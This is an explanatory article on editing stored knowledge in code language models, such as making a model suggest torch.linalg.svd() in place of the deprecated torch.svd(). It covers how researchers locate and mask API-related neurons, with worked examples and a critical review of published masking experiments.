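# Editing what code language models know: switching off or changing stored associations, and testing whether the edit holds

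## What does it mean to edit what a code model knows?

A code language model is a language model trained entirely or mostly on source code. Programmers use it to complete, write, translate or summarise programs. Training stores many facts about programming in the model, such as which functions a software library offers and what arguments they take. Some of these facts later go out of date. Knowledge editing means trying to change one of them by making a small, targeted adjustment to the trained model, without affecting anything else the model does.

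PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library for Python, supplies a typical case. For years programmers called torch.svd() to compute the singular value decomposition of a matrix, a standard way of factoring it into three simpler ones. PyTorch's makers have since replaced that function with torch.linalg.svd(), and according to PyTorch's *torch.svd* documentation page they will remove the old one in a future release. Programmers call a function in this state deprecated: it still exists, but new code should avoid it. (The functions a library offers to other programs, with their names, arguments and return values, make up its API, and people also say "an API" for a single one of them.)

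Code models keep suggesting old functions after they have been replaced. In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected real pieces of code that lead models to do this. One begins a function named svd_basis(points), subtracts the centre from the points, and stops just before the decomposition. The model continues with the old function, torch.svd().

### From a prompt to the next token

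A code language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In the simplest case, the choice between the old function and the new one after "torch." depends on whether "svd" or "linalg" gets the higher probability.

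A code model has usually learned both an API's deprecated name and its replacement. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, compared the likelihood of the two names in six open models by summing the log probabilities of each name's tokens. The models gave the old name a significantly higher likelihood when the preceding code came from a function that had used the old API, and favored the new name when the code came from a function that had used the new one. So editing such a model often means shifting the balance between two names it has already seen, more than teaching it a new one.

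The model passes the prompt through a stack of transformer blocks before computing probabilities. It represents each token position as a vector, a list of d numbers, and every block updates that vector twice. Self-attention brings in information from earlier positions, then a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. Each adds its output to the vector, so the vector that leaves a block is the one that entered plus the two outputs. After the last block, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to get one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

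Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and many editing methods go to work there. Their reason is a reading of these layers that Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, put forward. Leaving out bias terms, the layer computes

FF(x) = f(x Kᵀ) V

where x is the vector at one position, K and V are matrices of learned weights, and f is a simple function that acts on each number separately. The usual textbook choice for f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Written out row by row, the same formula is a sum:

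FF(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + f(x·k₃) v₃ + …

Each term corresponds to one neuron. The neuron's key k, a row of K, determines which inputs it responds to. The more closely x aligns with k, the larger the coefficient f(x·k). The neuron multiplies its value v, the matching row of V, by this coefficient and adds the result to the output.

### A layer small enough to work by hand

Suppose vectors have only two numbers and the layer has three neurons. Suppose also that the first number of the output counts in favour of "svd" and the second in favour of "linalg". (In a real model no single number stands for a token; the output matrix does the translating.) For the input x = (2, 1) the layer works like this:

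| Neuron | Key | x·k | After ReLU | Value | Adds to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (3, 0) | (6, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

The output is (7, 1), a strong push towards "svd", and nearly all of it comes from neuron 1.

If we set the key of neuron 1 to (0, 0), x·k₁ is 0 for every input, and since f(0) = 0, the neuron adds nothing. The output falls to (1, 1), which favours neither "svd" nor "linalg", so the prediction depends on the rest of the model. If we instead keep the original key and change the value from (3, 0) to (0, 3), the neuron still responds to the same inputs, but the output becomes (1, 7), and the layer now favours "linalg" as strongly as it used to favour "svd".

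Both edits also change the outputs for other inputs. For x = (1, 3), the original layer gives (10, 3), the layer with the zeroed key gives (7, 3), and the layer with the rewritten value gives (7, 6). "svd" still scores higher in all three, but its lead shrinks from 7 to 4 with the zeroed key and to 1 with the rewritten value. Only inputs that don't activate neuron 1, such as (−1, 2), keep their original outputs. This is a small example of the side-effect problem in editing, where changing a neuron affects every input that activates it, whether or not that input is related to the fact being edited.

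The argument from f(0) = 0 depends on the bias terms and on the choice of f. In the fuller formula in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the layer adds a learned constant to each x·k before applying f, and another vector at the end. A neuron with a zeroed key and a positive constant therefore still fires by the same amount on every input, unless the editor also zeroes the constant or the value. As for the choice of f, Geva and colleagues compare the feed-forward layer with an older design, the neural memory, which differs only in using softmax. There, a zeroed key would still get a positive weight, because softmax exponentiates each score and exp(0) = 1.

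Geva and colleagues tested this reading on a 16-layer model of English, trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled 160 keys and retrieved the 25 text beginnings that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, which is good evidence that keys detect something. They found 3.6 patterns per key on average, which is a first reason not to equate one neuron with one fact.

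The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues passed each value through the output matrix to see which token it favoured most, then compared that token with the one that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. In the lower ten layers the two almost never matched. In higher layers the match rate rose to about 3.5% of neurons, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still low. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it. The toy layer is unrealistic in this respect, because one neuron produces nearly all of its output. In a real model, hundreds of neurons may well jointly produce a habit like torch.svd(), so "the neuron that stores it" is shorthand at best.

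### Removing, replacing, correcting

Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024), in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, extended the key-and-value reading to two code models of 2.7 billion parameters each. They masked, or set to zero, the keys they had tied to an API such as NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays. They describe masking as a special case of editing. It aims only at removal, so the editor specifies what the model should stop producing but not what it should produce instead. That is enough for studying where knowledge is stored, but a programmer who needs a working call to torch.linalg.svd() gets little from a model that has only lost torch.svd().

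Replacing an association requires more than switching it off, because the edit must also specify a new answer. The neuron must still respond to the old contexts but push towards the new answer, as in the toy layer with the rewritten value.

Some edits correct knowledge that was never right. *Model Editing for LLMs4Code* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates outdated knowledge, which was right when the model learned it, from incorrect knowledge, which the model picked up from noise in its training data. *Neuron Patching* (2023) corrects incorrect knowledge at the level of single tokens. It compares the model's most probable token with the correct one. If they differ, it adjusts one neuron after another until the correct token becomes the most probable or the number of changed neurons reaches a limit. Technically this resembles replacement, but the correction is meant to apply more widely,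 because a plain mistake is wrong everywhere, while an outdated call is still right for anyone using the old version of the library.

For replacement and correction alike, Li and colleagues give a definition that most later work shares in substance. Call the original model f and the edited one f_e, and let the edit be a pair: an input x and the desired output y. Then the edit should satisfy

1. f_e(x) = y
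2. f_e(x′) = y for every input x′ equivalent in meaning to x
3. f_e(u) = f(u) for every unrelated input u

These conditions are usually called effectiveness, generalization and specificity. In the running example, x is the unfinished svd_basis function and y is torch.linalg.svd(). An equivalent input would be the same function with its variables renamed, and an unrelated input would be code that doesn't need the decomposition.

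Each of these conditions is easy to meet alone. A model that answered torch.linalg.svd() to every prompt would meet the first two, and an unedited model would meet the third. It is harder to meet all three at once, and to decide which code counts as "equivalent". Lin and colleagues add a fourth condition, portability, which tests the edit on real code that differs from x in both wording and purpose but draws the same deprecated call from the original model. Their example is a function that performs principal component analysis, a way of compressing data that also relies on the decomposition. If a model gets the renamed svd_basis right but this function wrong, it has learned something closer to a snippet than to a fact about PyTorch.

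The four conditions also leave some inputs uncovered. Lin and colleagues count an input as unrelated only if it contains neither the old call nor the new one. Their definition doesn't specify what an edited model should do when someone asks it to explain an old program that uses torch.svd(), or to extend a project tied to an old version of PyTorch.

### Why code is a special case

Most editing methods were developed for encyclopedic facts. *CodeUpdateArena* (Liu, Pandit and colleagues, 2024) uses the British prime minister as an example. After the edit, the model should complete "the prime minister of the UK is" with the new name. Such an edit is almost trivial to check because there is only one right answer.

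A programming task has many correct solutions, so a model can pass every test on a problem that seems to call for the changed function by writing a loop or using a different function instead. Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, call this a workaround. They distinguish it from adoption, where the program passes because it uses the changed API correctly. Only adoption is evidence that the edit worked, but the tests can't distinguish the two.

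Small errors also do much more harm in code than in prose, since a sentence with one odd word is still readable but a program with one wrong token may not run. Replacing torch.svd() takes more than a change of name, because the old function returns the compact form of the decomposition by default and the new one returns the full form. For a matrix of 5 rows and 3 columns, the first factor has 5 rows and 3 columns with the old function but 5 rows and 5 columns with the new one, so a program that then multiplies it by the 3-by-3 matrix of singular values now stops with an error. The outcome is worse with a square matrix. All the shapes agree and the program runs, but the new function returns the third factor already transposed (for complex numbers, conjugate-transposed), so the program continues with wrong numbers. An edit that changes only the function's name would cause these errors and still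 pass any check that looks only for the new name.

Liu and colleagues argue that editing code knowledge is the harder problem, partly because the model has to reason about what the changed function does in programs it has not seen, not just reproduce a statement about the change.

Facts about prime ministers and capital cities split into a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, has the capital, Paris. Locate-then-edit methods, which pick the layer thought to hold a fact and then rewrite its weights, rely on this split, treating the subject and relation as the key and the object as the value. The unfinished svd_basis function cannot be split this way. Its subject might be the points, the subtraction, the function's name or the programmer's unstated purpose, and the principal component analysis function that needs the same call shares almost none of its text. Lin and colleagues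 used all the preceding code as the key and the line with the call as the value, and they attribute the poor scores of such methods in their tests to this loose fit. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) calls one well-known method of this family "fundamentally inapplicable" to code. That is too strong, since both Lin's and Chhetri's groups did apply it, though experiments are needed to show whether it can work well.

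### Why anyone wants to edit

Libraries change faster than anyone retrains models. Chhetri and colleagues counted 834 API updates between versions 34 and 35 of Android, 200 between versions 1.0 and 1.5 of pandas (a Python library for data tables), 196 between versions 23 and 24 of Node.js and 104 between versions 1.9 and 2.0 of NumPy. A replacement may itself soon be deprecated. PyTorch deprecated torch.gels() in August 2019 in favour of torch.lstsq(), which it deprecated in June 2021 in favour of torch.linalg.lstsq().

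Wang and colleagues measured how often code models suggest deprecated APIs. They took 145 pairs of deprecated APIs and their replacements from eight Python libraries, then tested seven models, the newest from 2024, on 28,125 pieces of real code that stopped just before a call to one of these APIs. When a model chose either API in a pair, it chose the deprecated one 25% to 38% of the time. For PyTorch, the rate was roughly 50% to 70%.

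The models used either the deprecated call or its replacement in only 9% to 23% of completions. Within that group, GPT-3.5 chose the deprecated call 37.4% of the time, so the deprecated call appeared in about 5% of all its completions. Lin and colleagues quote the 37.4% as a share of the model's API predictions, which makes the problem sound bigger than Wang's data show.

Newer models still have this problem, but to a lesser degree. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, without tools or extended reasoning. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 points on functions that had stayed the same across versions and 86.1 on functions that had changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar gap. Telling the models which library version to write for did not improve their scores. The editing experiments mostly used far smaller open models, with 1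 to 7 billion parameters, released between 2022 and 2024, so their results may not carry over to these newer ones.

Editing has alternatives that are simpler to explain. One is to put the new documentation into the prompt. Cipollone and colleagues found that a description of the needed function, with its name blanked out, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from eleven mostly older models and 270 recent API changes. Given a short description of the change, the models adopted it at least partly in about 75% of their programs, but only 42.55% of those programs ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%. Another alternative is to repair the output afterwards. Wang and colleagues scan each completion for a deprecated name, replace it with the new one and have the model regenerate the rest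 of the line, which fixed over 85% of cases in the open models. Lin and colleagues object that the programmer has to wait for the scan and sometimes for a second run, and that replacing the name does not ensure correct arguments when the function's behaviour has also changed.

Cipollone and colleagues think editing still matters for coding agents, even though these models can look things up and run their own programs. An agent consults the documentation when something alerts it to a gap, and a deprecated function that still runs gives no such alert. But their data also complicate the case for editing. They parsed about 70,000 public lists of the library versions that projects depend on, and found that a large fraction of projects stay well behind the latest release. For those projects the old call can be the right one, so an edit that overwrites it everywhere would fix the model for some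 users and break it for others.

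## How do researchers find where a code model stores an API or a concept?

To change what a code model associates with torch.svd(), researchers first have to choose which weights to edit. The simplest method is to check which inputs activate a neuron. Other methods calculate how much the model's answer depends on each neuron, or corrupt the model's internal state and check which repair restores the answer. These methods often identify different parts of the model, partly because they measure different things.

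### Reading what makes a neuron fire

Haider and colleagues looked for API knowledge in CodeGen-Mono, which specialises in Python, and PolyCoder, which covers twelve languages. Each model has 32 layers of 10,240 neurons, or 327,680 neurons in total. The group collected 5,000 files each of Python, Go and Java from GitHub, ran code prefixes (beginnings of code, cut off at some token) through the models, and recorded how strongly each prefix activated each neuron. For every neuron, they kept the 50 prefixes with the highest activation, called its trigger examples. These should show what the neuron detects if its strongest activations are typical of the rest.

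Reading 50 trigger snippets for each of 327,680 neurons was impractical, so the group filtered the neurons with regular expressions, which are text search patterns. For NumPy, which programmers usually shorten to np in code, the pattern was "np.", and 114,020 neurons had at least one matching snippet. The group sorted these into five bands by number of matches, sampled up to five neurons per band in each layer, and read the snippets for 480 to 800 neurons per API.

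This filter is very loose. It links more than a third of the model's neurons to a single library, and one match in 50 is weak evidence that a neuron has much to do with NumPy. The pattern as printed would also match "input" and "unpack", because a plain dot in a regular expression stands for any character.

Most of the low-layer neurons that researchers examined respond to a keyword. Neuron 1 in layer 1 of CodeGen, for example, fires on "frame" in both frame_ab.shape[2] and start_frame_num. In higher layers, a neuron's triggers tend to share a theme more than a word. Neuron 3187 in layer 14 fires on calls such as np.sin and np.max, but also on a comment containing an equation. Neuron 2 in layer 32 fires on lines that compute a loss, the error measure that training tries to reduce, even when the word "loss" doesn't appear. Other neurons respond to the topic of images, and one of them fires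 on an array set to [0,255], the range of pixel brightness, even though the code doesn't mention an image.

The trend has exceptions. A neuron in layer 8 of PolyCoder already responds to different ways of reporting errors in Java. Haider and colleagues also acknowledge that a CodeGen neuron they labelled "slicing" (taking part of an array, as in lrs[:, 2:]) might only detect the colon.

*CSP-Atlas* (2026) uses 63,800 controlled prompts and a sparse 8-layer transformer to separate neurons that respond to a Python construct from neurons that respond to its bare keyword. For grammatical constructs such as the for loop, up to 62.5% of the most active units in the middle and late layers responded to the construct and not to the keyword alone. For Python's built-in objects, the responses came almost entirely from the token itself. A library function is more like a built-in object than a loop, so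 a neuron that seems to represent NumPy may be responding to the letters "np". It is not yet known whether the same split holds in ordinary, denser models.

### Polysemantic neurons

Some neurons fire on unrelated inputs, and researchers call them polysemantic. Neuron 1265 in layer 29 of CodeGen fires on a NumPy call that reads data from a buffer, on a comment about the dimensions of an image, and on the first line of a class called EditProfileViewTest, which presumably tests a web page. Switching this neuron off to remove what the model knows about NumPy also interferes with whatever the neuron contributes to web tests.

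The usual explanation is that a model needs to represent many more features than it has dimensions, so features share neurons. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a neuron that fires for Python syntax, academic citations, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Most neurons may have no clear theme. In *Precise and Interpretable Editing of Code Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Xue, Bolik and colleagues (2026) mixed 50 random neurons from layer 19 of CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter code model, with 50 units of a transcoder, a wide replacement layer trained so that few units are active at once. They judged the top triggers of each without knowing its origin. Of the 50 ordinary neurons, 4 had a clear pattern, 5 possibly had one and 41 had none, while 33 of the transcoder units had a clear pattern. Geva's annotators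 had found at least one pattern in every neuron they read, but they looked for patterns that recur among the triggers, whereas Xue's group required a consistent one.

Xue and colleagues also counted the neurons in that layer that are active when the model makes eight kinds of mistake translating Java to D, a much rarer language. On average, 5,514 of the 11,008 neurons had a positive activation, and 10,836 were active for at least one kind of mistake. Any positive activation counted, so many of these neurons may contribute almost nothing. Still, being active clearly isn't enough to tie a neuron to a particular piece of knowledge.

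### Scoring neurons by their effect on the answer

A neuron can fire strongly without affecting the answer, for instance because its value favours an irrelevant token. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) therefore scores each neuron by its contribution to the right answer. The paper uses BERT, an older 12-layer model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___".

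Let w̄ be the neuron's activation on the prompt. Let P(w) be the probability of the right answer when the experimenter sets the activation to w and changes nothing else, and let P′ be its gradient, the rate at which P changes as w changes. The score is

Attr = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

In practice Dai and colleagues took the gradient at 20 evenly spaced points between 0 and w̄:

Attr ≈ (w̄/20) · [P′(w̄/20) + P′(2w̄/20) + … + P′(w̄)]

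A simpler score, w̄ · P′(w̄), multiplies the activation by the gradient at that activation alone. The toy layer from earlier shows how this score can miss an important neuron when the probability is already close to 100%. Suppose the layer's two outputs are the scores of "svd" and "linalg", the only two tokens. For the input (2, 1), neuron 1 has an activation of 2, and "svd" has a probability of 99.8%. Setting the neuron to 0 would lower that probability to 50%. But at an activation of 2, the probability can barely rise any further, so the gradient is only 0.0074 and the simple score is 0.015. The integral gives 0.498, and its 20-step approximation gives 0.460, both much closer to the neuron's actual effect.

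The 0.498 is exactly P(w̄) − P(0), the probability lost when neuron 1 is at zero. This always holds when only one neuron changes, so the score amounts to a forecast of what removing the neuron would do. (Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds per fact, far too little for 20 separate runs on each of BERT's 36,864 feed-forward neurons. They presumably scaled many neurons together, which makes the equality approximate.)

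A neuron's high score on one prompt may reflect the prompt's wording rather than the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore wrote each fact in several ways and kept only neurons that scored high on most versions, starting with a threshold of 70%. Across 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.1 neurons per fact. That average is weak evidence of how BERT stores facts, because the group adjusted the threshold until the average fell between 2 and 5.

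Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for high activation lowered it by 1.5%. Some of the 29% drop is expected, because the score used to select the neurons already approximates the effect of removing them. I find another test, on web text, more convincing for what it measured, though not for its scale. The selected neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the answer (with the answer blanked out), and 0.019 on sentences with the subject alone. Neurons chosen by activation were about equally active on both.

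For code, the answer is rarely a single token. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) gives the usual adaptation, which replaces the probability of one token with the summed log probabilities of all the answer's tokens. An editor could then score `torch.linalg.svd` as a whole.

Activation is a poor guide in generative models too. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) compares several ways of picking the ten most important neurons for a fact. Zeroing the ten neurons chosen by the best method cut the correct token's probability in Llama-7B from 21.5% to 9.2%. Choosing neurons by activation size didn't help, because strongly active neurons may be promoting rival tokens. Deprecated APIs are a natural example, since the same unfinished line can activate neurons for both the old name and the new one.

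### Damaging the input and restoring one state

Causal tracing starts from a prompt that the model completes correctly, and takes three steps.

1. Run the prompt normally and save the internal vectors at every layer and token position.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors of the important input tokens, such as "Eiffel Tower", so that the right answer becomes less likely.
3. Repeat the damaged run many times, each time putting back one of the saved vectors.

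The effect of a restored vector is the share of the lost probability that it brings back:

effect = (P_restored − P_damaged) / (P_clean − P_damaged)

If the right answer has a probability of 80% in the normal run, 10% in the damaged run and 45% after a repair, the effect is 0.5. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this normalised form to compare models whose losses differ in size.

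Meng's group, who introduced the method, found the strongest effects for facts in the middle feed-forward layers of GPT models, according to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025). *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports two sites in all four models it covers. One is in the early to middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject, and the other is in the upper attention layers, at the position of the answer. Dai and colleagues found most of their knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers, but they examined only the position of the blank, which may explain part of the disagreement.

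Xue and colleagues adapted causal tracing to code. They added noise to one token at a time, then restored that token's vector one layer at a time, which gives a table with a row for each token and a column for each layer. They made separate tables for restoring only the feed-forward output or only the attention output. They report that in CodeLlama, the source code to be translated strongly affects the prediction, and that code knowledge sits in the middle layers, as factual knowledge does.

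The published evidence for this is two example cases, which give little support for a general claim about code knowledge. In the tables for whole vectors, high values in the lowest layers don't show that anything is stored there. They are inevitable, because restoring a damaged token right at the input undoes the damage. The tables for the feed-forward output are more informative about storage.

Even for simple facts, the layer identified by tracing can depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traces the association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". It concludes that the method may not be able to single out one layer. The traced layer also may not be the best one to edit. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*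 (2026), which applies the same kind of restoration to code, warns that results also depend on the type of damage, the size of the restored part and the measure of success. In code, it is also unclear which tokens to damage, because an identifier like `svd_basis` has no clear subject.

### Neurons for one language, layers for all of them

A programming language is a broader target than an API, and easier to test, because researchers have plenty of code in each language. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, borrowed a score called LAPE from work on human languages. For each neuron it takes the share of the time that the neuron is active in each language, rescales these shares so that they add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

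LAPE = −Σ p log p

Low scores mark language-specific neurons. Scores range from 0, for a neuron that fires for only one language, to log 12 (about 2.5), for one that fires equally often for all twelve languages in the study (eleven programming languages and English).

Kargaran and colleagues switched off about 400 such neurons per language and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. In Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, this usually hurt the intended language more than the others, but the difference was small for Java and C#, whose internal representations closely resemble those of other languages. In CodeLlama, switching off the programming-language neurons had little effect. Most of the neurons LAPE picked were in the lowest five layers, while those exclusive to one language were mainly in the top three.

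Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found that LAPE did worse still when the model had to write working programs. Switching off the "Java" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B slightly improved its Java. They proposed a score called PLS, which averages the following product over many pieces of code in a language:

PLS = |activation| × |gradient of the loss|

This is the simple activation-times-gradient score without the signs, computed from the prediction error on a whole piece of code instead of from one answer. A neuron belongs to a language if its score for that language ranks in the top 1% and is at least 1.5 times its score for any other language. Yin and colleagues include units in the attention layers as well as feed-forward neurons. The table gives the percentage of problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved in at least one of three attempts, before and after they switched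 off the neurons for that language. The random sets are the same size as the PLS sets.

| Language | Before | LAPE neurons off | PLS neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 47.56 | 45.85 | 6.71 | 31.10 |
| Java | 49.39 | 51.51 | 27.44 | 51.22 |
| Python | 46.34 | 42.77 | 7.93 | 37.80 |
| Go | 34.76 | 33.86 | 4.27 | 32.93 |
| JavaScript | 40.85 | 47.06 | 23.17 | 40.24 |

The Go neurons were the most specific to their language. Switching off these 315 neurons, 0.02% of the total, nearly eliminated the model's Go performance, left its Java score unchanged and lowered its Python score by less than two points. The Python neurons were much less specific, since switching them off also cut the JavaScript score from 40.85 to 9.15. This is possible because a neuron counts as a Python neuron even if its JavaScript score is two-thirds as high as its Python score.

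Switching off random sets of neurons also lowered scores surprisingly far. In the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, switching off the 9,400 Python neurons lowered the Python score from 76.83 to 43.90, but switching off 9,400 random neurons lowered it to 54.88. About two-thirds of the drop can therefore be explained without special Python neurons. The Go neurons again had a much larger effect than random ones. Switching them off lowered the Go score from 71.34 to 4.27, compared with 57.98 for random neurons.

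Yin and colleagues also looked for layers that represent what a program does, whatever language it is written in. For each layer, they compared the average vector for a function with the average vectors for the same function with renamed variables and for the same algorithm in another language. They then trained a linear classifier on each layer to predict each token's grammatical role. They call a layer a concept layer if the vectors stay similar and the classifier does badly. The concept layers were 8 to 15 in Llama 3.1 8B and 31 to 43 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

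The concept layers helped researchers recognise programs that do the same thing. Comparing vectors from layer 9 of Llama gave an F1 score of 0.823, against 0.684 when the researchers asked the model directly. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and its best value is 1. The result shows that the information is present in these layers, but not that it is stored there or that the model uses it when writing code.

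Kargaran and colleagues saw related signs that programming languages share concepts inside the model when they applied the output matrix to vectors from its middle layers. While CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, these vectors produced words such as "range" and "until", which are not keywords in either language. If languages share concepts in this way, editing a middle layer to change how the model uses a Python library could also affect the code it writes in other languages.

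### Correlation, sensitivity and intervention

Trigger examples, LAPE and comparisons between layers all measure whether something inside the model varies with a pattern in the code. Such a correlation is a reason to look there, but it doesn't prove that the output depends on that part of the model. LAPE's failure in Yin's test is a good example of the gap between correlation and dependence.

Tahimic and Cheng found the same gap with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's internal vector through a large set of units, few of them active at once. In Gemma-2-2b, a small general model, they picked one unit to predict wrong programs and another to steer the model towards correct ones. The predictor flagged 98.5% of wrong programs, and 70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong. Flagging nearly every program would do about as well if 70% of the programs were wrong,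 and another measure of how well the unit separated right from wrong was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Steering was a poor way to improve the code, since it fixed 4.04% of wrong programs and broke 14.66% of correct ones. The model did depend on the steering unit's direction, however, because removing it from the weights broke 83.6% of correct programs, against 19.0% for an unrelated direction.

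Gradient scores measure how much the output would change if a neuron's activation changed slightly. They take little enough compute to calculate for every neuron, but they can miss neurons when the model already gives its prediction a high probability, as in the toy layer. PLS also drops the signs, so it can't distinguish a neuron that raises the right token's probability from one that lowers it.

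Interventions provide the most direct evidence. Removing a neuron tests whether the model needs it, while restoring a state tests whether that state is enough to bring the answer back. The two tests can disagree when several neurons have the same effect. Suppose the toy layer had an exact copy of neuron 1. Switching off either one would lower the probability of "svd" from almost 100% to 99.8%, so each would look unimportant, but switching off both would lower it to 50%. If many neurons jointly support a call such as torch.svd(), testing them one at a time could miss most of them, so an experimenter would have to switch them off as a group.

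## What happens when the neurons tied to an API are switched off?

If a particular set of neurons holds what a model knows about NumPy, the model should get much worse at NumPy without them and stay about as good at everything else. Haider and colleagues ran this test on CodeGen-Mono and PolyCoder, using the trigger examples they had collected. A neuron counted as related to an API if code with that API appeared among its 50 triggers. They masked these neurons by setting their keys to zero, then measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly. (They don't mention zeroing the learned constants, which can keep a neuron firing.)

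The experiment used two targets per language. For Python these were NumPy and PyTorch, which appear in code as "np." and "torch.". For Go they were the packages log and time, and for Java the methods .equals( and .get(. For each target, the model processed 10,000 lines of code that contain it and 10,000 that don't, then processed the same lines again after masking.

In Python and Go, the model received the code up to the dot and had to produce what follows, such as "array" after "val = np.". This tests whether the model can recall NumPy's functions, but not whether it would have chosen NumPy. In Java, the model had to produce the method call itself, for example ".equals(" after "System.out.println(mystr".

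### What the models lost

The table gives the accuracies in percent. The relative loss is the drop divided by the starting accuracy, so for NumPy in CodeGen it is (61.06 − 41.07) / 61.06, or 32.7%.

| Model and language | Target | Accuracy on target | Relative loss | Accuracy on other code | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, Python | np. | 61.06 → 41.07 | 32.7% | 61.53 → 58.10 | 5.6% |
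| CodeGen, Python | torch. | 59.32 → 48.36 | 18.5% | 61.74 → 60.70 | 1.7% |
| PolyCoder, Python | np. | 55.19 → 41.26 | 25.2% | 80.18 → 76.18 | 5.0% |
| PolyCoder, Python | torch. | 54.61 → 34.77 | 36.3% | 79.92 → 77.38 | 3.2% |
| PolyCoder, Go | log. | 69.23 → 62.13 | 10.3% | 71.52 → 70.60 | 1.3% |
| PolyCoder, Go | time. | 67.23 → 35.42 | 47.3% | 71.52 → 64.56 | 9.7% |
| PolyCoder, Java | .equals( | 75.59 → 63.09 | 16.5% | 79.91 → 77.87 | 2.6% |
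| PolyCoder, Java | .get( | 47.67 → 23.52 | 50.7% | 79.77 → 68.87 | 13.7% |

For "torch." in PolyCoder, the paper lists a drop of 4.0 points on other code, but the scores in that row differ by 2.54 points (79.92 minus 77.38). The drop in the row above is exactly 4.0, so this is probably a copying error.

In all eight rows, accuracy fell proportionally more on the target than on other code, by a factor ranging from 3.7 for `.get(` to 11.4 for `torch.` in PolyCoder. The masks were therefore selective, but they were incomplete, since even `.get(` kept about half of its accuracy. The side effects were sometimes large. Haider and colleagues report no significant decrease outside the target, which is hard to accept for `.get(`, where the masked model made about 11 more mistakes per 100 predictions on unrelated Java.

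Losses on the target and on other code also tend to rise together. The two hardest-hit targets, .get( and "time.", have the two largest losses on other code, and the least affected target, "log.", has the smallest. Differences in mask size could explain this, because a larger mask would do more damage to both the target and other code. Kargaran and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of programming languages by masking the same number of neurons for each language.

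The two accuracy columns also measure different tasks. In the target test, the model always predicts a function or method name, while in the other test it predicts the next token in ordinary code, which is often a bracket or a comma. PolyCoder started at 55% on NumPy and 80% on other Python, so the NumPy test was clearly harder. If masking weakened the model in general, hard predictions might suffer first, and the result would look selective even if the masked neurons had no special link to NumPy. A stricter test would mask the NumPy neurons and measure what the model writes after "torch.", but the paper doesn't report one.

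### Does this show that the knowledge is localized?

Haider and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge is localized in identifiable neurons and that precise editing is therefore plausible. They give two reasons why accuracy on the target didn't fall to zero. They looked at only the top 50 triggers, so they switched off a small percentage of all neurons. They also left polysemantic neurons alone for fear of damaging the rest of the model.

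Both reasons weaken the conclusion they are meant to defend. If the model still knows NumPy because the filter missed many neurons, its knowledge of NumPy is spread beyond the neurons the filter found. If polysemantic neurons are the reason, part of that knowledge can't be removed without affecting something else. It was also unrealistic to expect accuracy to fall to zero, because a model that always guessed the most common function after "np." would be right some of the time.

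The claim of a small percentage is doubtful, since the filter for "np." matched over a third of CodeGen's neurons. By the paper's stated rule, one matching trigger is enough to mark a neuron for masking, so the mask would cover all of these except the polysemantic ones. The description of the experiment doesn't give the number of masked neurons or explain how the researchers recognised polysemantic ones. They can't have sorted so many by hand, since they read the triggers of only a few hundred neurons per API. They may have used a stricter threshold. The paper mentions a neuron with 40 NumPy triggers out of 50 as an example of how they narrowed the search, but it states no such threshold for masking.

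Without the number of masked neurons, it is hard to tell how concentrated the knowledge is. Losing a third of CodeGen's NumPy accuracy would be strong evidence of concentration if it took 500 masked neurons, but evidence that the knowledge is spread out if it took 100,000.

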